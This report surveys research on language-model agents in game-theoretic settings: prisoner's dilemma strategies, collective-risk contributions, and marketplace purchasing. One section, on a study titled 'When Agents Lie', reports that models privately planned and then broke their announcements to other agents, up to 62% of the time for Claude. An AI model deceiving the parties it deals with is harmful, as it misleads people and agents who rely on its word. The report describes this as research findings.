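| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Generous tit-for-tat loses a third of a point per round against a permanent cheater, but gains 0.72 points per round with a copy of itself when 1% of moves are flipped. This makes it worthwhile unless most partners are cheaters. Grim trigger protects its user from cheaters, but a single accident leads to permanent conflict.

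### Strategies that models write in advance

Most agents choose their moves one at a time, but a language model can also write a complete strategy beforehand for an ordinary program to follow. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, partly because earlier models that chose move by move had failed even to detect that an opponent was copying their moves.

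GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts (the instructions a model receives). The first prompt only described the game. The second added an instruction to criticise and rewrite the strategy. With the third, the model read a story with the same structure as the game, such as a negotiation over trade rules, and turned its plan for the story into a strategy for the game. GPT-4o translated every strategy into code, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each action had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

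These are the average points per round when cooperative strategies played each other:

| Model and prompt | Without noise | With 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

This much noise would take 0.11 points from even two players who always tried to cooperate. GPT-4o's strategies still did fairly well, scoring about as much as win-stay lose-shift with the first two prompts and as much as generous tit-for-tat with the story. Two of Claude's three sets scored less than plain tit-for-tat, which is known to do badly when players make mistakes. All six sets scored respectably without noise, so a test without mistakes would not have revealed Claude's weakness.

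The story prompt helped Claude a lot under noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model interprets possibly accidental behaviour better when it is given a real-world situation. They also found that Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which may partly explain its difficulty with noise. Accidents alone will put one player behind in a noisy game, and a strategy that retaliates whenever it is behind will then punish a partner who did nothing wrong.

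The cooperative strategies were somewhat exploitable too. Under noise, GPT-4o's plain cooperative strategies earned 1.69 points against its aggressive ones, which earned 2.17. But the aggressive strategies would have done better by cooperating, since cooperative pairs earned 2.62.

If the strategy is written down, the user can read it and test it against thousands of simulated partners before using it with a real one. It is much harder to inspect an agent that decides from scratch each week.

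Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the noisy games, he reports the results of a simulated competition instead of points. The competition starts with twelve players, four of each attitude. It repeatedly copies one player, favouring high scorers, and removes another at random, until all twelve share the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, a third of competitions would end with only aggressive players.

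Without noise, between 2% and 27% did, depending on the model and prompt. With noise, 14% to 40% did, and the share rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. Noise therefore removed much of the advantage of cooperative strategies. It seemed to affect Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than its predecessor, with cooperative outcomes falling by 6 percentage points on average instead of 13, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4).

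Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 competitions per condition, so the percentages are fairly precise for the strategies he had. But each model wrote only 25 strategies per attitude and prompt, and running more competitions can't show whether another 25 would behave the same way. Each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so some of the differences between companies may come from coding ability.

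### When the future gets shorter

An agent should also adapt when the rules change. Cheating a tit-for-tat partner once gains 2 points now and costs 3 in the next round, but only if there is a next round. If the game ends after each round with probability w, honesty pays as long as

3 × (1 − w) ≥ 2, or w ≤ 1/3.

Against a partner playing grim trigger, the limit on the ending probability is 1/2, because that partner punishes for longer. If the ending probability is 10% or 25%, models should therefore keep cooperating with partners who retaliate, and if it is 75%, they should stop.

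Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested all three probabilities. The researchers, from King's College London and Oxford, ran seven tournaments in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. The prompt gave the payoffs, the ending probability and the history of the match, set the goal of maximising the total score, and asked for a reason before each move. These are the shares of moves on which the two more advanced models cooperated:

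| Ending probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini adapted, while GPT-4o mini cooperated by default and did so even more when it should have stopped. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but still concluded that cooperating "could foster trust".

After each phase of a tournament, successful players multiplied at the expense of the others. At 75%, GPT-4o mini disappeared after two phases, while Gemini grew from 2 players to 16. These counts exaggerate the difference for a user who cares about points. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points per move and Gemini 2.21, though GPT-4o mini earned its average in the early phases, when there were more cooperators. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in this one.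 Its behaviour was so uniform that bad luck probably doesn't explain its disappearance, but the final numbers of players could well differ in another run.

### Asking models for their whole strategy

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments, including Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models*, mostly recorded how particular games turned out. Such records show how a model played against the partners it met. Pal and colleagues instead asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. One can use the answers to calculate how a model would fare against any partner that looks back only one round.

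They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, in about 40,000 calls altogether. With the usual payoffs and a neutral description of the game, the models nearly always started by cooperating and went on cooperating after mutual cooperation. They differed in what they did once someone had cheated:

- Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver.
- GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, which is a version of grim trigger.
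- Gemini 2.5 Pro played something like win-stay lose-shift, but cooperated only 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection.
- GPT-5 fell between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver.
- Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times out of 50 after a partner had cheated it, close to the one in three that Nowak and Sigmund's formula allows.

Pal and colleagues did not add noise, but we can use their numbers to calculate how one mistake would affect two copies of the same model. A pair of Llamas would spend about four rounds away from mutual cooperation, counting the mistake itself, and a pair of Geminis nine or ten. Two copies of Claude would take turns defecting until the next mistake, while two copies of GPT-4o would defect until the end of the game. These differences would not appear in a short game without mistakes, where all these pairs usually cooperate throughout.

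The researchers then tested ending probabilities of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability rose, as theory predicts. Claude and Llama did not change their answers, which Pal and colleagues count against them. That criticism is only partly fair, because the models had no reason to stop cooperating at 1%, 10% or 20%, where cooperating with a partner who retaliates is still the best response.

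A shorter future should, however, make a model less forgiving. With both forgiveness and a chance of ending, the condition for honesty becomes

3 × (1 − g) × (1 − w) ≥ 2,

which lowers the highest safe rate of forgiveness from 33% to 26% when w is 10%, and to 17% when w is 20%. Llama played grim trigger at all four values. That leaves no forgiveness to exploit, and no partner could gain by cheating it even at 50%. Claude's Forgiver is harder to defend. A permanent cheater earns 5 and 1 in turn against it, an average of 3, which is exactly what honest cooperation pays. Since the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will end makes cheating the better choice.

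Changing the payoffs revealed a failure that led to larger losses. Pal and colleagues used a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each player x. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 + x, and the cooperator gets 0. They raised x from 0 to 10, making cooperation steadily less worthwhile. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini all moved towards harsher strategies, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting at the highest values. Claude played Forgiver at every value below 10.

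A player who always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x points a round, which is more than the 10 points from cooperating once x exceeds 5. With x at 8, the defector would average 13 points and Claude 4, although Claude could guarantee itself 8 by always defecting. The user would lose half of that guaranteed income because the agent did not respond to a change in the payoffs that was described in its instructions.

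In tournaments between the five models' strategies, however, Claude won 12 of 15. The other four models were mostly cooperative, so Claude's strategy, Forgiver, faced few cheaters. Its success would be weak evidence of how it would do in a market with cheaters.

### One sentence can change the strategy

Pal and colleagues also added single sentences to the neutral prompt. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost all the time, while Llama switched to grim trigger and GPT-5 played a randomised win-stay lose-shift. "Think about fair outcomes" made all five play strategies close to Forgiver, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally.

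The first of these sentences is close to what a user who wants a good deal would write. If the shop and the dealer both write it, and both use one of the three models that turn to defection, each will earn about 1 point a round instead of 3. The sentence changed the models' behaviour even though it added no information about the game, since the neutral prompt had already explained that the final reward was the total number of points.

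Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise the total score, but at a 10% ending probability both advanced models still cooperated on more than 85% of moves. They used smaller versions of the models, which may explain the difference. The response format may also explain it, because they asked for a reason before each move, whereas Pal and colleagues demanded a single letter and no explanation. Having to write out its reasons may make a model take the partner's retaliation into account. Testing both formats on the same model could show whether the format matters.

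Smaller changes to the prompt also affected behavior. Llama was fairly forgiving when the prompt described an interaction over "several rounds". Adding a sentence that gave a 1% ending probability turned it into a grim trigger player, and raising the probability to 50% had no further effect. Llama seems to have reacted to the sentence being there, not to the number in it. When the prompt showed two past rounds instead of one, Claude sometimes defected after mutual cooperation because its partner had cheated it in the earlier round.

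Asking the same question 50 times can't reveal this sensitivity to wording, just as test runs on a single day can mislead the shop. A shop that wants to know how its agent will treat dealers should test several wordings of its instructions, including the one it will use.

### Differences between companies and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, over 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

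A higher cooperation rate does not mean an agent plays better, because cooperating with a permanent defector is a mistake. The rates are more useful for showing how much behavior can change between model versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A shop that updated its agent might find that the new version treats the same dealers quite differently.

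Affonso overstates this danger once, claiming that a company switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. Defection less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, and part of that fall may come from Nano models being smaller. GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model, cooperated 48.4% of the time.

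The last round is a clear test of adaptation, because a player who knows that a game has ten rounds always earns more by defecting in the tenth, when no punishment can follow. Of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, while the other four cooperated to the end. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10% to 20%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did not defect at the end in Pal and colleagues' games, so Google's models may have started doing so only in a newer generation.

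An agent that fails to defect in the last round loses few points. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates throughout earns 30 points in ten rounds, and one who defects only in the last round earns 32. A player who always defects, as GPT-5 Nano nearly did, earns 14, so the user of such an agent would lose more than half of the available points. Most partners are not the perfectly rational players for whom economists would call permanent defection the rational solution of a ten-round game. The user of a Claude agent would lose 2 points, and might not mind if he hopes to trade with the same dealer again.

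### How strong is the evidence of fast adaptation?

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) report much quicker adaptation than the other studies would suggest. They had language models play against 240 classic strategies, with 20 runs of each pairing. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. In some games the partner changed strategy midway, which none of the experiments above tested. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover from such a change, compared with 5.4 rounds for ten human participants.

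This result does not deserve much weight. Singh and colleagues do not name the models. Their abstract has the models matching or beating people at adapting, while their introduction has people adapting faster. Some of the payoffs are also impossible if they are points per round, as they appear to be. Against a fixed strategy, the model supposedly cooperated on 81.4% of moves and earned 4.25 points. But cooperating never earns more than 3 points and defecting never more than 5, so the most it could have earned is

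0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37.

The measure of adaptation is also questionable. It counts how many rounds after the switch a player takes to recover, meaning to return towards its earlier level of cooperation. But when a cooperative partner starts to defect all the time, the best response is to stop cooperating for good. In those games the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% and then slowly climbed back, so a user would have lost points through the apparent recovery. A better measure would count the points lost compared with the best response to the new partner.

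The ten people cooperated on 69% of moves against the best model and 79% against a fixed strategy. This is very weak evidence of how people treat an AI partner, because the sample is small and the paper has these errors.

Without this study, the results conflict less, but they are still mixed on whether models respond to incentives. Much of the remaining conflict comes from differences between models. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini the same wording, and the two did opposite things at a 75% ending probability. Pal and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted to a prompt that did not affect Claude and Llama. This may be because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason internally before they answer, but Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

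Prompt wording also accounts for some of the variation, since adding one sentence could change a model's strategy more than a fiftyfold change in the probability of the game ending did. A finding that a model "cooperates" or "ignores incentives" therefore applies to the model as prompted in that test.

The effect of opponents is harder to judge. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, three language models played against one another, against a program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and against a player that moves at random. Gemini cooperated on 92.5% of moves, compared with 85.2% against the classic strategies at the same ending probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that Gemini recognised more capable opponents. But a tit-for-tat player would also cooperate more against more cooperative opponents, without changing its strategy.

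How often a model forgives is more informative. In a tournament that kept bringing back a random player, Gemini cooperated after 11.0% of its partners' defections, up from 3.4% in the tournament without this rule. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 15.5% to 23.4%. Forgiving more is the right response to accidental defections, but not to a player that always moves at random, because its next move doesn't depend on what the other player does. The rates could also have risen because the models faced different histories, since they could see up to 20 earlier moves and different partners had defected at different times. To show that a model can tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, a researcher would have to give it the same partner twice, once defecting by accident and once on purpose.

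## Do agents respond to the stakes and to the other parties?

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, and the only risk to each is what the other might do. Many decisions that a user might delegate involve a larger group and an outside danger. Suppose six shops are on a street that sometimes floods, and each has an agent that decides how much to pay towards a shared barrier. A half-built barrier protects nobody, so each agent has to consider both the chance of a flood and how much the other five are likely to pay.

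### The collective-risk game

Researchers devised the collective-risk game to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it holds less, there is a probability p that a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining money. Nobody gets contributions back.

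The fair share is an equal split of the target, which comes to 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes this much, each player keeps 20 units for certain, while if no one contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average.

| Risk of disaster (p) | Contribute nothing, miss the target | Fair share, reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
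| 90% | 4 | 20 |

The group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below 50%, and exactly 120 when it is above.

At low risk, an agent that wants the highest average payoff doesn't need to predict what the others will do. If the risk is 10%, contributing 20 units leaves it with at most 20, whereas contributing nothing leaves it with at least 36 on average. Likewise, at any risk p, contributing more than 40 × p units is worse than contributing nothing. At high risk, the best choice depends heavily on what the others do. One player can contribute at most 40 units, so if the other five contribute nothing, the best response is to contribute nothing too, even at 90% risk.

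A contribution cannot help the player who makes it if the risk is zero, if the pool has already reached 120, or if the pool can no longer reach 120 in the remaining rounds. An agent that contributes in any of these cases wastes its user's money, however cautious the user is.

### Almost the same contribution at every risk level

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play 3,950 of these games. They chose one model from each of five companies, of the kind that a business might use to run many agents at once. There were four designs:

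- six copies of one model played together at eleven risk levels, from 0 to 100%;
- six copies played again with changes to the prompt, or with questions about the payoffs;
- one model played with five partners that followed a fixed script;
- two models shared a game, one of them with between one and five of the six seats.

This table shows the average contribution per player in the first design, where each model played with copies of itself. The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels.

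| Model | 0% risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |
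| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | | 25.5 |

Four of the models contributed about as much at 10% risk as at 90%. Grok's contributions varied, but they were nearly as high at zero risk as at 90%, and the increase between 10% and 90% risk almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. By contrast, people playing under the same rules in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

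An extremely cautious agent could have a reason to pay the fair share at 10% risk, since that guarantees it 20 units. To prefer this to a 90% chance of 40 units, it must value 40 units at most 11% more than 20. Caution can't explain why every copy of Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok paid at zero risk. Luna paid nothing at zero risk and 20 units at every other level, so its payments depended on whether there was a risk but not on how large it was.

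Grok's players gave too much and Qwen's gave too little. Grok's groups usually reached the target of 120 in the sixth or seventh round, and each player then gave another 13 units. Qwen's players almost always gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. Its groups reached the target in 2 of 110 games. They would have reached it in all 110 if every player had repeated its ninth move.

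### Why success in self-play does not show adaptation

Gemini reached the target in all 110 of its games, but this doesn't show that it handles shared risks well, because a one-line program that always contributes 2 units would have the same record. Gemini's players contributed exactly 2 units in 99.7% of cases. This strategy is the best the group can do at 90% risk, but at 10% risk it leaves each player 16 units worse off on average, even though the success rate is still 100%.

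Self-play hides the problem because all six players share the same habit. If their payments happen to add up to 120, no player meets a partner who pays too little or too much, so the game doesn't test whether the model would notice one. The success rate also doesn't show how much the players paid to succeed. Grok and Gemini both succeeded every time, but Grok's players kept a quarter as much money as Gemini's.

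### Knowing the better option and choosing it

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the payoffs. In 30 extra games per model, they asked one player in rounds one, five and ten which plan for the whole game gives more money on average: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. They asked in a separate call, so the answer never became part of the game.

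Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At 10% risk, 97% of these three models' answers in rounds one and five were that contributing nothing pays more. The players who gave these answers contributed 20.1 units on average at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing pays more, which is wrong at 90% risk, but still contributed 18 units.

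The gap is real but easy to over-interpret, because the question puts the two plans side by side, whereas a player choosing a move must first think to compare them. The game prompt also did not include the player's goal. It described the pool as a "climate account" and stated that contributions "must" reach 120, which a model could reasonably take as an instruction.

Replacing these words with neutral ones made little difference, since most models still paid at zero risk. The researchers then added a sentence saying that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". These are the average contributions with that sentence in the prompt:

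| Model | 0% risk | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Adding a sentence that stated the goal nearly stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing at zero risk, but they still contributed the full fair share at 10%. Only Luna adapted properly. At 10% risk, its players now kept 32.3 units and missed the target, leaving them with an average of 0.9 × 32.3 = 29 units, compared with about 20 without the sentence and a possible maximum of 36. Qwen contributed less at every risk level, including 90%, where its groups never reached the target.

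A user should tell an agent clearly what they want, because several models wasted money without such an instruction. Testing the instruction in an obvious case isn't enough, since Claude and Gemini would pass a test at zero risk and then overpay at 10%. The instruction's effect also doesn't carry over from one game to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, Pal and colleagues found that telling models to maximise their points made three of them defect almost all the time.

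### Partners that follow a script

In the third design, one model played with five partners that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. The model was shown their past moves but not told that they followed a script. It should contribute nothing if its partners always give 0, because the pool can't reach 120, or if they always give 4, because the pool reaches 120 without its help. If they always give 2, the pool reaches 120 only if the model gives 20 units in total, so it should give nothing when the risk is below 50% and 20 units when the risk is above 50%.

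The copying partners kept giving 2 units whatever the model did, and the results with them were almost the same as with partners who always gave 2. The table shows the model's average contribution with the other three kinds of partner. The last column shows how many units the model contributed after the outcome could no longer change.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 | Paid too late to matter (partners give 0 / give 4) |
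|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 / 16.2 |
| Best response | 0 | 0 or 20 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

The models played 186 of the 1,000 scripted games perfectly. In all 186, the perfect total was 20 units, which is what most of the models contributed by default. The models always contributed something.

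That standard is a little harsh, because an agent that doesn't know its partners may sensibly pay for a round or two to see what they do. Luna gave only 4.5 units to the generous partners, about two rounds' worth, and ended with 35.5 of a possible 40. That reason doesn't justify the payments in the last column, which Qwen and Grok made in nearly every game. Qwen gave more to partners who gave nothing than to partners who paid their share.

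Most of the models responded to the other parties but barely to the stakes. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk level and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, risk would explain half of the variation. Claude, Gemini and Luna seem to follow a simple rule of contributing their share until contributing more can't affect the outcome.

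Grok mostly repeated its opening move, which it made before it could know anything about its partners. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and with 2 in the rest, and this choice alone explained 74% of the variation in what it gave.

### One late shortfall

In the fourth design, two different models shared each game. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Five copies of Luna with one Qwen succeeded in 9 of 30 games (30%), compared with 78% for six copies of Luna. Five copies of Claude or Grok with one Qwen succeeded in all 30, because they contributed more than they needed to, which was enough to cover the shortfall.

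Qwen caused most of these failures by not making its last contribution. When one more round of fair shares would have met the target, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Of the 323 failed games that included Qwen, 298 would have succeeded if it had given 2 units instead of 0 in the last round and every other move had stayed the same.

Skipping that payment is a bad choice even for a selfish player. Suppose a player has given 2 units in each of nine rounds, and the group succeeds only if the player gives 2 more. Paying leaves the player with 20 units for certain. Not paying leaves 22 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of loss, which is less than 20 whenever p is above 9% and is 2.2 when p is 90%.

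Yet Qwen's users might not notice, because all players in a game share the same pool and face the same disaster, so whoever contributes less always ends up with at least as much as the others. Only 9% of the games Qwen shared with Gemini reached the target, but Qwen's players still earned 0.8 units more than Gemini's on average. A shop owner who compared his Qwen agent only with his neighbours' Gemini agents would conclude that Qwen was the better choice.

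Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens if users choose this way by letting agents repeatedly copy whichever model earned more. In a population of six agents, Qwen won. At 90% risk, games in the resulting mix of models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini won at moderate and high risk, because agents then competed with agents outside their own group. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight agents.

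Mixing models could also help. When one Grok played with five Qwens, 25 of 30 games succeeded, but this left Grok worse off. Luna gave only 10.5 units when it played with five Groks, so it took advantage of generous partners without being told to.

### How far the results reach

These were not the strongest models available. The tested versions of Qwen and Grok don't reason before answering, and the prompt told all five models to output only their decision. Letting models reason first might well help. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which normally do so, adjusted to the payoffs when some other models didn't. But the five models answered the payoff question under a similar restriction, and three usually got it right, so a lack of room to calculate can't be the whole explanation for those three.

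Stronger reasoning would not necessarily make agents adapt to the risk either. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which reasoning models more often left others to contribute in public-goods games. In the collective-risk game, contributing less is right at 10% risk but disastrous at 90%, so a model that always contributed less would have a different default without adapting to the risk. It is still unknown whether today's best models change their contributions with the risk.

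The prompt also hinted at an equal split by describing the target as "an average of 2 per player per round" and giving a contribution of 2 every round as an example. Removing both hints did not lower any model's average contribution. Gemini could work out the split itself by dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds. Qwen and Grok contributed more without the hints, about 35 and 40 units. Qwen then reached the target every time, but its players earned an average of 5.2 units instead of 10.8. A target that doesn't divide evenly would better test whether the models tend to choose round numbers.

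The researchers also tested the sentence about the user's goal in only one wording, and only in self-play. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so some contributions in late rounds may be arithmetic errors. Claude managed the sum, though, since in the last round it gave nothing 89% of the time when the pool was already full and 12% of the time when it wasn't. Each condition had only ten games, which is enough to detect differences as large as 0 versus 20 units but not small ones.

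Some users may want an agent that pays its fair share by default. The owner of a shop on the flooded street, for example, may not want his agent to gamble with his neighbours' livelihoods or get a reputation for shirking. This default serves him well when the risk is high, and it does better than people, who reached the target only half the time at 90% risk. It is harder to defend at 10% risk, where all six players would be better off on average if nobody paid, and at zero risk it helps no one. A user who wants his agent to pay its share whatever the risk can tell it to, but two models here still paid the fair share after the prompt had told them that only their own money mattered.

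An earlier experiment with people suggests the same thing. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues had people play this game. Huynh and colleagues report that those who delegated to artificial agents succeeded more often. Those agents were not language models, so the result doesn't show that a user can trust a language model with such a decision. It does make it plausible that delegation can help a group stick to a plan. The result is also limited because success in this game means reaching the target, which is worth the money only when the risk is high.

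### When the other parties lie

The players in these games could not talk, but in most real dealings they can, and what they say may be false. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three larger models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each set-up. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and then made its choice. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it saw its own ratings before the next round.

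How often a model broke its word depended on the game. Claude never did so when the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but it acted against 62% of its announcements when one member had to volunteer to take a loss for everybody. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. In the games where models broke their word most often, the agent's private plan described the deception beforehand more than 90% of the time. A written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision, but these plans make it unlikely that the models broke their word by accident.

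Being lied to did the most harm in the diner's dilemma, in which five people order separately and split the bill equally. Judging by the sample payoffs in the prompt, the expensive dish is worth 5 points more to the person who orders it and adds 6 to the bill. That person pays a fifth of the increase, or 1.2, and so gains 3.8 points whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheaper dish.

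| Group | The single agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llamas | | 2.99 |
| Five GPT-5.2s | | 2.00 |
| One Llama with four GPT-5.2s | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama with four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude with four GPT-5.2s | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Self-play is misleading here too. Llama did better than the other model shown when playing with copies of itself, but it did badly with anyone else. It could have guaranteed itself 2 points by always ordering the expensive dish. Its losses continued through all ten rounds, even though it saw after each round who had lied. Its losses were larger when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcements.

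Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treats announcements as promises, while GPT and Claude treat them as talk. That may be right, but the five Llamas nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they can't simply have been following each other's announcements. Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's score implies that it ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Running the same games without announcements would show how much of Llama's loss came from believing lies.

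GPT and Claude, the strongest models in any of the group games here, avoided being exploited by each other but did not find the better outcome. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they never used that trust to switch to the cheap dish, which would have given everyone 3 points instead of 2.

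The losses were much smaller in the other games. In the public-goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund, the gap between a lone agent and the rest was at most 0.45 points, and in three others it was below 0.40. Users have most reason to worry when someone else gains money directly from their agent's trust, as when splitting a bill.

### Choosing among businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft that is closer to ordinary shopping. In it, 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents, which represent either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's agent searches a list, messages businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

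The customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything he asked for. The researchers set the value of a complete purchase at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $20, the customer gains $40 − $18 = $22 from a complete order that costs $18. If the agent pays $18 at a restaurant without the parking he needs, he loses $18.

With an ordinary search, the agents built on the leading companies' models did better than picking a restaurant at random from those with the right menu, and better than picking the cheapest without checking the extras. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches directly, some models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the best possible result. So the agents could ask useful questions and compare a few good options.

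Agents did worse when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post on the same experiments, shows that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent only about five to ten messages per customer however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 110 messages when it had 100 results, but its customers were still worse off than with a short list.

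One likely reason is that the agents usually accepted the first offer they received. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. The lowest rate among models that made purchases was 60%, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. An agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first, and Bansal and colleagues suggest this is why longer lists lead to worse purchases.

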